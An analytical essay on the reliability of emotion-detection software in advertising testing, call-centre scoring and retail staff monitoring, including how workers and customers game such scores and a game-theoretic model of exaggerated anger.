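Even a detector with good error rates can be wrong in most of the cases it flags if the emotion it looks for is rare. Suppose a call centre handles 1,000 calls and the customer is angry in 50 of them. If the detector catches 80% of the angry calls and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it flags 40 angry calls and 95 others, so about 70% of its flags are wrong.

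| | Angry | Not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged calls, or 30%, are actually angry. The other 95 are calm calls flagged by mistake, and they outnumber the angry ones because so many more calls are calm. The vendor could still advertise an accuracy of about 90%, since the detector classifies 895 calls correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly.

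The same detector's flags would be much more reliable on a complaints line. If 300 of 1,000 callers were angry, the detector would flag 240 of them and 70 others, so 77% of its flags would be right. A buyer therefore needs to know both the detector's error rates and how common anger is on the company's own calls. The example also assumes that someone has checked the detector against what callers felt, which is generous because most tests check it against what listeners heard.

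### Three claims a score can support

Whether a score is good enough depends on what someone concludes from it. The most modest conclusion is that a facial movement occurred, such as the corners of a viewer's mouth going up, and software can often detect that. By 2019, according to Barrett and colleagues, programs agreed with expert coders on more than 90% of facial movements in well-lit, frontal pictures of posed faces. In pictures from everyday life, accuracy fell below 83%. Barrett and colleagues say companies should claim only to detect movements, because the technology "detects facial movements, not emotional expressions".

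A stronger claim is that two groups reacted differently on average, for instance that viewers enjoyed one cut of an advertisement more than another. The large webcam study supports this, at least when viewers are willing to be expressive. Whether a difference in smiles also predicts sales is a separate question.

Averages can be informative even when most individual scores are wrong. In the call-centre example, the detector would flag 100 of 1,000 calls if nobody were angry. Each angry call adds 0.7 flags on average, because its chance of being flagged is 80% instead of 10%. A manager who knows these rates and sees 135 flags can work out that about (135 − 100)/0.7 = 50 calls were angry, without knowing which ones.

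But this works only if the error rates are the same everywhere. Suppose the detector tends to mistake the accent in another region for anger, and wrongly flags 20% of calm calls there. With the same 50 angry calls, it would flag 230 calls in total. The manager's calculation would then give 186 angry calls, and collecting more calls would not correct the error.

The boldest claim is that a particular person feels a particular emotion. An employer relies on this claim when it marks down an agent for one hostile-sounding call, and some workers complain that the software misreads them. The evidence for this claim is much weaker. The standard expression of an emotion appears in perhaps a quarter of the episodes in which people feel it, and few studies report how often it appears when they don't. Even Cowen and colleagues' models, which used far more than six expressions, were only modestly accurate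 for individuals. A detector that uses information about the person and the situation might be considerably more accurate, but a company would have to demonstrate that for its own product.

### Once the score is worth raising

Researchers usually test a detector on people who have nothing to gain from a particular score. A company that then rewards someone for raising or lowering the score changes the conditions the test depended on.

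People can easily produce the faces that detectors recognise best. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* found that observers recognised posed expressions on film more often than spontaneous ones, and judged them more intense but less natural. Observers also recognised more intense expressions more often, and software showed a similar pattern of successes and errors. Someone who wants a high joy score therefore has reason to put on a big, obvious smile. If many people do this, more of the high scores will come from smiles made for the camera, and scores will correlate less strongly with enjoyment than the researchers measured.

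Averaging across viewers loses much of its advantage when an editor keeps whatever scores highest, because the detector's errors no longer cancel out. The editor may keep a joke that makes nearly all viewers grimace in a way the detector misclassifies as a smile. These errors all raise the average, so a larger audience only makes the wrong result look more certain.

The call centre's manager could run into the same problem. Suppose the company starts paying agents a bonus for having few angry calls. Some agents learn to transfer irritated customers, or hurry them off the line, before the customers raise their voices. The customers are as angry as before, but the detector now catches only 40% of the angry calls instead of 80%. It flags 20 angry calls and the usual 95 calm ones, 115 in all. Using the error rates from the original test, the manager would calculate that the number of angry calls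 had fallen from 50 to about 21.

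## Do advertisements that draw more smiles sell more?

Advertisers need to know only the average reaction of an audience, which emotion detectors estimate much better than one person's feelings. But advertisers want sales, and a viewer who smiles must still notice whose advertisement it is, want the product and buy it. Several studies have tested how well smiles predict these later steps, most of them with help from companies that sell smile measurement.

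### From a webcam to a smile curve

*Facial coding* means recording the movements of people's faces, now usually with software, and inferring their reactions from those movements. Robert Cluley's *Interesting numbers* (2022) describes how it works as a business. In 2016 he joined a global marketing company, which he calls Super, as an unpaid junior analyst for six months.

A client gives Super an advertisement to test. Super recruits viewers from the client's target audience and rewards them for recording themselves by webcam as they watch. The viewers also answer questions about the brand, their feelings and whether they intend to buy. Another company's software then estimates the probability that the face in each frame shows a smile. The average of these estimates over all viewers, plotted across the length of the advertisement, is the *smile track*.

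An analyst turns this curve into advice. When it rises, he assumes that viewers found that moment funnier than the one before. He also compares men with women, younger viewers with older ones, and the curve with those of past advertisements, which he picks by intuition. He told Cluley that most Indian consumers smile more and that people don't get excited about banks, so a low curve may be a good result for a bank.

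Suppose the curve for a 30-second advertisement stays near zero while the product is on screen, then climbs to 0.3 when a dog runs off with somebody's sandwich. The agency might move the product to the end and bring the dog in sooner. If a new group of viewers smiles more at this version, it replaces the old one. Re-editing an advertisement to raise the curve is optimization, unlike just testing a finished one. Choosing among several cuts, or spending more money on airing the ones that score best, is also optimization. According to Cluley, Unilever has used facial coding to test every advertisement for its brands since 2015.

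### Liking the advertisement and wanting the product

McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent*, collected 12,230 recordings from 1,223 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They used 170 advertisements first aired between 2001 and 2012, mostly for pet care, confectionery and food. Participants first rated how likely they were to buy various brands, on a scale from 1 to 5. At least three days later they watched ten advertisements, rated how much they liked each one, and rated the brands again. The study used the change in a brand's rating to measure how much its advertisement had raised *purchase intent*.

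In 83% of the frames in which the software found a face, it detected no smile, disgust, raised eyebrow or other expression it was looking for. But about 72 people watched each advertisement, and at least one of them always reacted visibly. For each advertisement, the researchers averaged the viewers' curves for smiles, disgust, raised eyebrows and valence. They then summarised each averaged curve by its mean, maximum, minimum and overall slope, which gave 16 numbers per advertisement.

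A classifier then used these numbers to predict whether the advertisement was above or below the median for liking, and then for purchase intent. Each figure in the table is the chance that the classifier would rank a random advertisement from the upper half above a random one from the lower half, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Test | Liking | Purchase intent |
|---|---|---|
| Faces only | 0.78 | 0.76 |
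| Faces, product category and country | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Viewers the classifier had not learned from | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The bottom row is the most relevant for a company testing a new advertisement on new people. McDuff and colleagues suggest that purchase intent was predicted less well there because the classifier had less training data, but they had removed only ten of 163 advertisements. The figures in their abstract, 0.85 for liking and 0.78 for purchase intent, are for the about 75 advertisements meant to be amusing.

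Liking and purchase intent were almost unrelated across the advertisements, with a correlation of 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If both follow bell curves, an agency that always picked the better liked of two advertisements would get the larger rise in purchase intent about 52% of the time. The true link could be somewhat stronger, because with some 160 advertisements a true correlation of about 0.2 could produce a result this low by chance, and small changes on a five-point scale are hard to measure precisely. Even at 0.2, the agency would be right only about 56% of the time.

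Faces predicted both liking and purchase intent, but the two hardly went together, so the classifier must have relied on different patterns for each. Viewers tended to like advertisements in which smiling rose over time and reached a high peak. Purchase intent also seemed to depend on when the brand appeared. Among the example curves that McDuff and colleagues published, every advertisement that raised purchase intent more than the median showed the brand shortly before the peak in smiling, and none of those that the classifier correctly put in the lower half did. One other advertisement also showed the brand shortly before the peak but did poorly, perhaps because disgust peaked just after the brand appeared. An agency that simply tries to get more smiles therefore ignores much of the information about persuasion in the recordings.

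Mars, which makes pet food and confectionery, helped pay for this study. Two of the four authors, Rana el Kaliouby and Rosalind Picard, had co-founded Affectiva, whose software the study used.

### Can an advertisement be too entertaining?

*Why, When and How Much to Entertain Consumers in Advertisements?* (Teixeira, Picard and el Kaliouby, 2013), which the same two founders co-wrote, tested this directly. It analysed the reactions of 178 people to 82 advertisements for drinks, sweets and alcohol. Each person watched 20 of them and could skip any by pressing the space bar. Software measured the intensity of their smiles from 0 to 1. After each advertisement, they rated how likely they were to buy the brand.

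The more people smiled, the more likely they were to watch to the end, with no sign of levelling off. Purchase intent rose with smiling only up to a point and then fell. In the researchers' model, the direct effect of an average smile intensity *s* on purchase intent is

0.905*s* − 1.014*s*²

which is highest when *s* is 0.905/(2 × 1.014), or about 0.45. Smiling also helps indirectly, because people who watch an advertisement to the end are more willing to buy. Adding this effect moves the peak to about 0.55.

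Few advertisements in the study came near that level. The average smile intensity was 0.23, and the advertisement that drew the most smiles, a Mountain Dew spot with Abraham Lincoln, averaged 0.37. Teixeira and colleagues write that as many as a quarter of television advertisements have passed the optimum, but their figure is the share of advertisements that made at least one viewer smile more than that. By their model, most of these advertisements could have drawn more smiles from a typical viewer without becoming less persuasive. The estimate of the curve's downward bend is also quite uncertain.

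Their result about timing has more practical importance. They split each viewer's smiles into those before and those after the first clear view of the brand, and left out people who had already seen the advertisement. Smiles after the brand appeared went with higher purchase intent. Smiles before it did not help, and a lot of them may have done slight harm. (The manuscript's abstract has these two the wrong way round, but its results and its advice to managers are consistent.)

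Teixeira and colleagues considered two explanations. Entertainment might take up time that the advertiser could have spent on the product, or viewers might associate their good mood with a brand only if they already know whose advertisement they are watching. The second fits the data better, because under the first, smiles would also be harmful when they came after the brand appeared.

This would be a problem for the agency with the dog. Its re-edit moved the product from the start to the end, so all the new smiles come before viewers know what the advertisement is for. The smile track goes up and more people watch to the end, but purchase intent may go down. Showing the brand first also has a drawback, because earlier research by Teixeira found that people then skip more.

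The study compared existing advertisements rather than versions of one advertisement with the brand in different places. Advertisements that hold back the brand may also differ in other ways, such as telling longer stories, and the researchers could control for only some of these, including length, creativity and amount of information. They also divided viewers into two types. The larger type, 57% of viewers, showed the rise and fall, while the others mostly became keener to buy the more they smiled.

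An advertiser may also want people to share the advertisement. *Why Do Some Advertisements Get Shared More than Others?* (2020) used facial expressions to study sharing and concluded that it depends mainly on arousal. Emotions that stir people up increase sharing and calm ones reduce it, so a contented smile may be the wrong reaction to aim for.

### What the sales figures add

People may say they will buy a chocolate bar and then not buy it, so sales are a better test than stated intentions. In 2013, Affectiva and Mars presented a study that compared facial reactions to advertisements with each advertisement's effect on sales. According to Best Practice AI, which reproduces Affectiva's account, Mars chose advertisements whose performance it could classify with high confidence as good, average or bad. Most were entertaining, but some had done well on sales and others badly.

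Affectiva reports that both surveys and facial expressions predicted sales, and that adding facial expressions to the survey answers made them 8% better at telling good advertisements from bad. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and its practical value depends on how well the survey did alone, since an 8% improvement on near-guesswork would be of little use. Affectiva also describes one case in which only the facial expressions were right and another in which only the survey was.

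Accounts of this study give different sample sizes. Affectiva's summary lists 1,153 people and 115 advertisements, and *Do emotions in advertising drive sales*, Researchscape's report on the conference talk, also gives 115 advertisements. The conference abstract by Kodra, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2013) mentions 140 advertisements and more than 1,000 viewers. A case study of Affectiva's work for Mars reports more than 1,500 people and over 200 advertisements. Most likely, the final sales analysis covered 115 advertisements, the abstract's total includes some that were later dropped, and the largest figures include further testing.

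The sales study probably also shares many of its recordings with McDuff and colleagues' work on liking and purchase intent. Both cover the same countries, main product categories and years in which the advertisements aired, and Affectiva's total of over 11,000 recordings is about what 1,153 people watching ten advertisements each would produce. So the two should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

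McDuff gave a more direct answer about smiles when he presented early sales results at a conference, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine. Advertisements that drew few smiles and many negative expressions did worst. The other three combinations, including few smiles with few negative expressions, did about equally well. If that is right, an advertiser should avoid annoying people without making them smile, but gains little by turning a mild reaction into a big smile. McDuff had only the products' general sales figures, which also depend on factors such as price and season, so he could easily have missed a modest benefit from smiles.

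Mars later ran a larger study with Realeyes, a competitor of Affectiva, covering 149 advertisements for 35 brands and 22,334 people in six countries (The Drum, 2017). The software looked for happiness, surprise, confusion, disgust, engagement and head movements. Mars's research laboratory at the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre, helped design the study, according to Research Live's *Emotional measurement predicts sales lift with 75% accuracy*. The 75% in the title is how often the method could tell advertisements with a high effect on sales from those with a low effect.

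Suppose that half of a company's advertisements sell well and the method correctly classifies 75% of each kind. Then 75% of the advertisements that pass the test will sell well, compared with 50% of those chosen at random. Realeyes' *Prepare for Sales Lift* states that Mars used the predictions worldwide for its most important brands, so that 70% of its media spending went to high-performing advertisements. Realeyes credits this with tens of millions in extra sales a year for more than five years, without specifying a currency. These are also vendor figures, and the sales claim depends on an estimate of what Mars would have sold if it had allocated its spending differently.

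Realeyes' target is better than a smile score because its model learned which reactions went with sales. It can still go wrong, though more slowly, if those reactions stop predicting sales. An agency that looks only at smile tracks will miss that change, but Mars will notice it if it keeps measuring how new advertisements affect sales.

### Why marketers use it anyway

The industry argues that facial coding avoids some weaknesses of surveys. People answer surveys after the advertisement is over, and McDuff pointed out that they may feel pressure to report feelings they didn't have. A survey also cannot easily show which second of an advertisement worked. Another argument is speed. A human coder may need six hours for one minute of video, and Cluley cites an estimate by McDuff and el Kaliouby that computers had done more than 50 years' worth of coding in 72 hours.

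Cluley thinks marketers value the method largely because a computer produces the numbers. That makes the curve look objective, which lets analysts add interpretations it doesn't support. The software outputs a probability that a face shows a smile, but Super's analysts told clients that viewers had smiled. They also searched the survey for comments that fitted their explanation of the curve and presented these as "drivers" of the viewers' responses.

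The analyst in charge of facial coding used only the smile curve and ignored the curves for surprise, concentration, shock and dislike. He was short of time, believed most brands wanted smiles, and thought a smile was harder to misread than other expressions. But negative expressions mattered in both the purchase-intent study and McDuff's early sales results, so he left out some of the most useful data.

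Cluley also argues that the research behind facial coding is circular. Companies promote the method as a replacement for unreliable surveys, but researchers validate it by comparing its results with survey answers. This criticism is fair for the studies of liking and purchase intent, but it applies less to the Mars studies, which used sales data.

Super's staff had the impression that clients enjoyed discussing the results but rarely changed their marketing because of them. Cluley thought the reports comforted marketers and helped them do what they were going to do anyway. If the scores rarely changed decisions, these companies may have suffered little harm from Goodhart's law, though they were also getting little for their money. Cluley studied only one supplier and did not observe how clients used its reports. Mars relied far more on Realeyes's score, if the vendor's description is accurate.

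### A poster with no editor

In July 2015, the advertising agency M&C Saatchi put up a digital poster on London's Oxford Street that redesigned itself. A Kinect, a motion-sensing camera made for video games, monitored the people nearby. The software used a *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled on evolution, which treated each design's text, layout, font and image as genes. It discarded designs that got no response and combined features of successful ones to make new designs. It also changed a few features at random to try combinations that neither parent design had.

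The accounts differ on what counted as success. Joseph (2015) reports in *Rise of the machines* that a design succeeded when people looked at it. Bauer Media Outdoor's launch statement (2015) describes engagement by whether passers-by looked happy, sad or neutral. If looking was enough, an ugly or alarming design could do as well as a charming one. An editor can reject a design that attracts attention for the wrong reason, but the poster's software had no information about why people looked. It also had no information about sales, and M&C Saatchi had not yet tried the system with a client.

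David Cox, the agency's chief innovation officer, hoped the poster's designs would become less varied as unsuccessful elements died off. That would not have proved that the designs were improving. In a small population, some elements disappear by chance, as genes do in nature, so variety shrinks even if nobody prefers one design to another. The agency could have tested for improvement by alternating its final designs with some of the original ones and comparing the reactions.

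The poster could vary only the elements that people had supplied, and its first run on Oxford Street was brief. Cox said that in the short term the system might be more useful for choosing among a few options in a half-finished advertisement. The poster is an early demonstration of automatic optimization on human reactions, but there is no evidence that it led to better advertisements or harmful ones.

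### Predicting the smiles

Human viewers make facial-coding tests slow and expensive, and software could replace them. Cluley reports that McDuff and el Kaliouby had analysed about 2.2 million recordings from 500,000 people by 2017. A developer could use such an archive to train a model that predicts how much viewers will smile at each moment of a new advertisement. An agency using the model would then choose advertisements by their predicted smiles, when smiles are themselves a proxy for sales.

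Predicting an advertisement's smile score instead of measuring it with real viewers adds another source of error. Suppose the predicted score has a correlation of 0.8 with the score from real viewers, which has a correlation of 0.3 with sales. If the prediction contains no other information about sales, its correlation with sales is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

Choosing advertisements by predicted smiles could still lead to more sales, even though the prediction is the weaker measure, because it lets an agency compare many more cuts. The following estimates assume that scores and sales effects follow bell curves. If an agency shows five cuts to real viewers and picks the one with the highest smile score, its sales effect will on average be 0.35 standard deviations above a typical cut's. If software generates 1,000 cuts and the agency picks the one with the highest predicted score, the average gain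 is 0.78 standard deviations.

When a model predicts how much viewers will smile at each of 1,000 cuts of an advertisement, the top cut's predicted score is more than three standard deviations above average. If the model's errors have a heavy tail, a single error may account for most of that margin. The top cut could then be one that nobody would smile at, whereas an odd cut that wins a test with real viewers has at least made their faces move in a way that the detector counts as smiling.

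Tastes also change. A model trained on ten years of successful ads with dogs would keep recommending dogs after people had grown tired of them, and the agency couldn't tell from the predictions alone. One ordinary test, showing the winning cut to a few dozen real viewers, would catch many of these mistakes. It would not catch a cut that puts the dog before the brand, because viewers would still smile at it.

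## What happens when employers score and reward emotion?

Unlike people watching an advertisement at home, call-centre agents whose pay depends on sounding friendly have a reason to talk in ways that raise the detector's score, and they can start on the next call. Customers can also adapt once they notice that a company treats its angriest callers best.

### Advice during the call, a score after it

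Some call centres use emotion detection to advise agents during calls. *AI in the Workplace Is Already Here. The First Battleground?* (Bannon, 2023) describes a re-enacted call that the software company Nice uses as a demonstration. A hotel guest complains that a cooking smell has made the room unbearable. The screen shows the guest's sentiment falling, and prompts tell the agent to speak more slowly, take ownership and be empathetic. The guest's sentiment improves after the agent offers a suite on another floor. A Nice vice president compared the prompts to collision detection in a car.

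The guest in the demonstration cheered up after being upgraded to a suite. An agent who can't offer an upgrade would receive the same prompts but have little more than a sympathetic voice to respond with.

Other companies analyse the agent's voice. The insurer MetLife monitors its agents' pitch and tone, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. Christl (2023), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, found vendors whose products rate "friendliness" and "empathy" from tone of voice, or tell agents during the call how to speak.

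Employers can also score each call and use the results to rank, coach or pay the agents. Christl describes agents collecting points through the day for behaving as the employer wants, and wallboards that display a team's performance figures to everyone in the room. He worked largely from vendors' documentation, which shows what the software lets employers do but not how many do it.

Employers can score a call on both the customer's feelings and the agent's behaviour, and the two scores can differ. Comcast, the American cable company, uses Nice's software to detect customers' sentiment and to grade agents on behaviours such as being "warm and friendly". An agent who pleasantly refuses a refund that the customer is owed could score well on friendliness and badly on customer sentiment.

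Neither score by itself is a good measure of the agent's work. Customers may be furious about a bill that the agent had no part in, so an agent who gets the worst calls will have the unhappiest customers. Agents have far more control over their own friendliness, so grading them on it is fairer, but they can raise that score without solving anybody's problem.

### Magic words

Chasity Miller, a Comcast agent, told Bannon she scored exceptionally high. She said the system rewarded phrases such as "superfast" and "let me summarize everything we did today", which came easily to her. She believed it also rewarded an enthusiastic voice, and that she could insult a customer and still score well if her pitch rose at the end of the sentence. "I don't think I'm a better performer," she said. Many long-serving colleagues scored worse, she thought, because they weren't saying "the magic words".

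Comcast told Bannon that it scored only the words in transcripts and had turned off pitch and tone analysis because it did not make the scores more accurate. Nice said it had dropped such measurements too. Agents who can't see the scoring rule respond to what they think it is. If both accounts are accurate, Miller's lively intonation no longer helped her score, though her supervisor had told her it did.

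Lise Hildebrand Stern, who has tinnitus and speaks in a monotone, worked for the cable company Spectrum. Her supervisor listened to her calls and told her she was doing a really good job, but her sentiment scores kept falling. She never found out which words she was missing, and after nine months she quit. Spectrum's parent company said that sentiment was one component of its reviews, that employees also received human input, and that the system did not score pitch or tone.

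A former Comcast agent with a Filipino accent had ranked in the company's top 100 for four years in a row. After automated scoring began, her sentiment scores fell below the required level, although her supervisor said she was using the right words. An accent can still affect scores based on a transcript, because the software first has to transcribe the words correctly. The British phone system at HomeServe, a home-repair company, kept failing to send callers to the right department because it mistook "leak" for "lake". An agent could lose credit for a word that raises the score if the software made a similar mistake.

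These are a few people's accounts, and the companies dispute parts of them. They do show how a score can be too high or too low for the quality of the service. Miller thought her score was higher than her work deserved, while Hildebrand Stern's score evidently seemed too low to her supervisor.

### Pay that depends on every call

Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers at British call centres in November 2025 (*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, 2026). In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. Software may score the emotions of a smaller share, because some employers might record calls without analysing them for sentiment.

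Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said sentiment-related measures could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. For someone who earns £26,000 a year, £2,600 of it variable, that would be as much as £1,040. The 40% figure comes from the representatives, not from payroll records.

Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Managers and outside developers typically assured them that it analysed only the technical content of a conversation. Many representatives suspected that it also analysed tone, and many thought it might penalise accents or disadvantage neurodiverse workers. Many managers seemed to have only a limited understanding of how the scoring worked, so their assurances may not settle whether tone counted. Workers felt less negative about the tools where they could easily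 challenge a score and a manager could correct it.

Employers present the software as more objective because it scores every call, while supervisors used to listen to a sample. Miller liked this, since a manager had previously graded only one or two of her calls a week. But averaging over more calls reduces random error without removing bias, so a small bias can have more effect on a ranking.

If an agent's call scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average of six graded calls a month would typically be off by about 4 points, and the average of 600 by about 0.4. Suppose one of two equally good agents loses 3 points on every call because of her accent. She would rank below her colleague in about 70% of months if six calls each were graded, and in practically every month if 600 were. A human grader may be biased as well, perhaps more so, but a small bias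 can't keep an agent at the bottom of the ranking every month when only a handful of calls are graded.

### Friendliness at the counter

In February 2026, Burger King was testing headsets with an AI assistant called Patty in 500 American restaurants (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). Patty answers questions about recipes and warns managers when the drinks machine runs low. It can also record when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share this with managers. Burger King called it a coaching tool and said, "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts."

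heise online's *Burger King* reports that the company's digital chief, Thibault Roux, said the phrases feed into a measure of each branch's friendliness and that managers see anonymised totals. It was unclear how the company calculates friendliness from the phrases. HRD's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the tool is not designed to track or evaluate employees saying specific words. That is hard to reconcile with Roux's account, unless the spokesperson meant that Burger King does not track individuals. But WBUR's *AI comes to the Burger King drive-thru* (2026) describes the headsets as giving workers a "friendliness score".

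A branch total gives each worker less reason to game the software, because one person's extra thank-yous hardly change it. The branch manager has a stronger reason, and can raise the total by telling everyone to say "please" twice. On a late shift with three people, the manager could also make a good guess at who is lowering the total.

Polite words are especially easy to produce, and Burger King seems to want to measure more than words. Roux told People Matters that the company was working on ways to capture the tone of conversations too.

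Some fast-food monitoring systems give individual employees scores and rankings that can influence scheduling, discipline and job security, according to QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026). The article summarises an investigation by the news outlet Capital & Main into technology that Domino's, Papa Johns, Burger King and others use or test, which tracks things ranging from delivery drivers' speed to employees' friendliness. It doesn't specify which chains score individuals, or how much friendliness counts in the scores.

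The Japanese supermarket chain Aeon scores its staff's smiles with a system called Mr Smile. Lu (2024), in *Japan supermarket chain uses AI to gauge staff smiles, speech tones*, reports that Aeon was using it in 240 shops to rate shop assistants' attitude from more than 450 elements, including facial expressions. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Teaching How to Smile Beautifully* describes it as a training program in which employees practise a greeting, receive a score out of 100 with live feedback on their smile and voice, and can earn a certificate for excellent results. The article gives 240 as the number of employees who could train with the system, not the number of shops.

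In a practice session, employees learn to smile much as an actor would, and the score isn't meant to measure how they feel. Rating them while they serve customers, by contrast, would give them a reason to keep up the practised smile all day.

Aeon had tried Mr Smile for three months in eight stores with about 3,400 employees. According to The Express Tribune's *Japanese supermarket uses AI to measure employee smiles*, service attitude improved by up to 1.6 times during the trial. If Mr Smile itself measured the improvement, the trial showed that staff can learn to score higher on it, but not whether shoppers enjoyed their visits more.

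### Acting for the software

Service workers have always had to manage the feelings they show, as when a waiter smiles at a rude guest. Sociologists call this *emotional labour*. When emotions are scored, workers must also meet the scoring system's criteria for a happy face, which may differ from the guest's. The office company WeWork once developed a prototype that tracked workers' moods, and an uncomfortable smile was enough for a high score, according to a 2026 column in The Irish Times.

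Workers expect to put on such a performance. In UMSI's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024), Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan describes a survey of 289 people meant to represent the United States population. She and her colleagues added 106 people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people living with mental illness, because these groups may be more likely to suffer harm. Of the respondents, 32% saw no benefit to themselves from emotion detection at work. Privacy was the most common concern, at 51%, and 36% worried that employers would accept wrong readings at face value.

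Some participants said they would refuse to work under such a system, and others said they would act in ways that got them a favourable reading. One expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking even when alone in my office", and to be distracted and unproductive as a result. An employer who bought the software to look after staff well-being would then see a worker who looked contented but was more exhausted from masking. The survey recorded what people had experienced or expected, so it can't show how many would keep masking, or for how long.

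Andalibi argues that even accurate software would add to workers' emotional labour and reduce their privacy. The Decoder summarises an article in The Atlantic in which Ellen Cushing worries more about the software working than failing, because if it works, employees would have the additional job of seeming cheerful enough.

Job applicants have even more reason to fake emotion. The Irish Times reports that the start-up Imentiv AI offers to read candidates' emotions from their faces and voices. A lot depends on an interview, and it is short enough that nearly anyone can keep smiling throughout. The employer also can't compare how an applicant behaves in the interview with how they behave on an ordinary working day. An applicant who has a naturally flat expression, or who comes from a place where people smile less at strangers, could lose the job to someone who is no keener on it but better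 at acting.

### Customers who exaggerate

Companies also use detected anger to decide which customers to help first or compensate most, which gives customers a reason to sound angrier than they are. Some already exaggerate complaints to chatbots to get bigger discounts, according to Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?*. *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out what happens when customers deliberately exaggerate their anger and the company knows it. An earlier version of the model appears in Yu's 2023 dissertation, *Algorithms and User Behaviors*.

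Each customer has a natural level of anger η, which is how angry he or she would sound with nothing to gain. The company would like compensation to equal η, but it only observes the anger *x* that the customer shows. It therefore pays

*y* = *βx* + *β*₀

where *β* is the extra compensation for each point of shown anger and *β*₀ is a fixed amount. Exaggerating takes effort, which is less for people with a high acting ability γ. The customer's payoff is

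*sy* − (*x* − η)²/γ

where *s* is how much a point of compensation matters to the customer. One more point of anger brings in *sβ* and costs 2(*x* − η)/γ in effort. The customer keeps going until the two are equal, at

*x* = η + *sβ*γ/2

Customers therefore exaggerate more when compensation matters more to them, when the company responds more strongly to anger, and when they are better actors. How much they exaggerate does not depend on how angry they really are.

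In this example, a company has four equally common types of customer. Two have a natural anger of 4 and two have a natural anger of 10, and each pair contains a poor actor (γ = 2) and a good one (γ = 6). The company pays half a point for each point of anger plus a fixed 2.5, and *s* is 2.

| Customer | Natural anger | Shown anger | Compensation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyed, poor actor | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9.5 |
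| Annoyed, good actor | 4 | 7 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Furious, poor actor | 10 | 11 | 8 | 15.5 |
| Furious, good actor | 10 | 13 | 9 | 16.5 |

Without a detector, the company would pay every customer 7 points and each would have a payoff of 14. So the detector benefits furious customers and hurts annoyed ones. Among equally angry customers, better actors get more. The average payoff falls from 14 to 13 because the company pays out the same total and everybody spends effort on exaggerating. No customer can do better by being the only one to stop exaggerating. For example, a furious poor actor who spoke naturally would get 7.5 points of compensation and a payoff of 15, half a point less than by exaggerating.

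The company still does better with the detector. Yu measures the company's loss as the squared gap between the compensation it pays and the customer's natural anger. Paying everyone 7 leaves a gap of 3 each time, so the average loss is 9. With the detector, the gaps are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so the average loss is 2.5. The detector helps because the company allows for the average exaggeration in its fixed payment, and furious customers still sound angrier than annoyed ones.

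The company should not respond too strongly. If it gave a full point for each point of anger, customers would exaggerate twice as much and its loss would rise to 4. It does best at about 0.7 of a point, with a loss of about 1.8. Yu finds that a company should usually discount detected anger. But in a market where the calmer customers tend to be the better actors, the company may do best by giving more than a point for each point of anger, even though everyone then exaggerates more.

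Random errors don't make the detector worthless either. When the company responds to anger only slightly, the benefit of telling customers apart grows in proportion to *β*, while the loss from random errors grows with *β*² and is much smaller. In a private phone call, the company therefore always does better by responding somewhat to anger than by ignoring it. In public, other people read the exaggerated complaints, and Yu adds a loss of λ*x*² for this. In the example, once λ exceeds about 0.32, the company does best to ignore anger and pay everyone the same.

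A detector that overestimates everyone's anger by the same amount does no harm in the model, because the company can lower the fixed payment to match. But Yu assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to who the customer is. If it scored an accent as anger, the company would overpay customers with that accent.

### When a better detector makes things worse

Compensation might matter three times as much to the same four customers if they were trying to get an urgent medical appointment. For that case, the table compares no detector with two kinds of detector, with the company choosing its best response to each. The noisy detector makes random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. As in Yu's analysis, the total is the company's loss plus what customers lose by exaggerating.

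| | Company's loss | Customers' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Noisy detector | 5.4 | 4.2 | 9.6 |
| Perfect detector | 4.1 | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| Perfect detector, limited response | 6.0 | 1.3 | 7.3 |

A perfect detector is best for the company but worst for everyone combined. The company trusts it more and so responds more strongly to anger, which leads customers to exaggerate more. Yu calls this a "rat race". Noise in the detector makes the company more cautious, and the effort this saves customers outweighs the harm to the company from mistakes.

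The last row shows that limiting how strongly the company responds to anger is a better remedy than a bad detector. If a rule capped compensation at about 0.19 of a point per point of anger, the company could still tell furious customers from annoyed ones, and customers would exaggerate far less. Yu therefore recommends regulating how strongly companies use emotional data rather than banning its use.

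Noise in the detector doesn't help when little is at stake. At the original value of *s*, customers exaggerate only moderately, so a more accurate detector benefits the company more than it hurts customers. The totals also depend on the assumption that a point of loss to the company counts the same as a point of loss to a customer.

The company always loses from extra noise in this model. However, *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* finds that noise may increase an employer's profit from monitoring employees. Yu cites an earlier model by Braverman and Garg that suggests one way this could happen. In that model, people pay a fixed cost to game the system and either get a prize or don't.

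Suppose an employer offers a monthly bonus of £100 to agents whom the software rates as friendly. Half of the agents are friendly by nature, and the others can fake it with effort that they would value at £70 a month. If the detector measures friendly behaviour perfectly, faking is certain to earn the £100, so every agent sounds friendly and gets the bonus. The employer pays £100 per agent and still can't tell which ones are friendly by nature.

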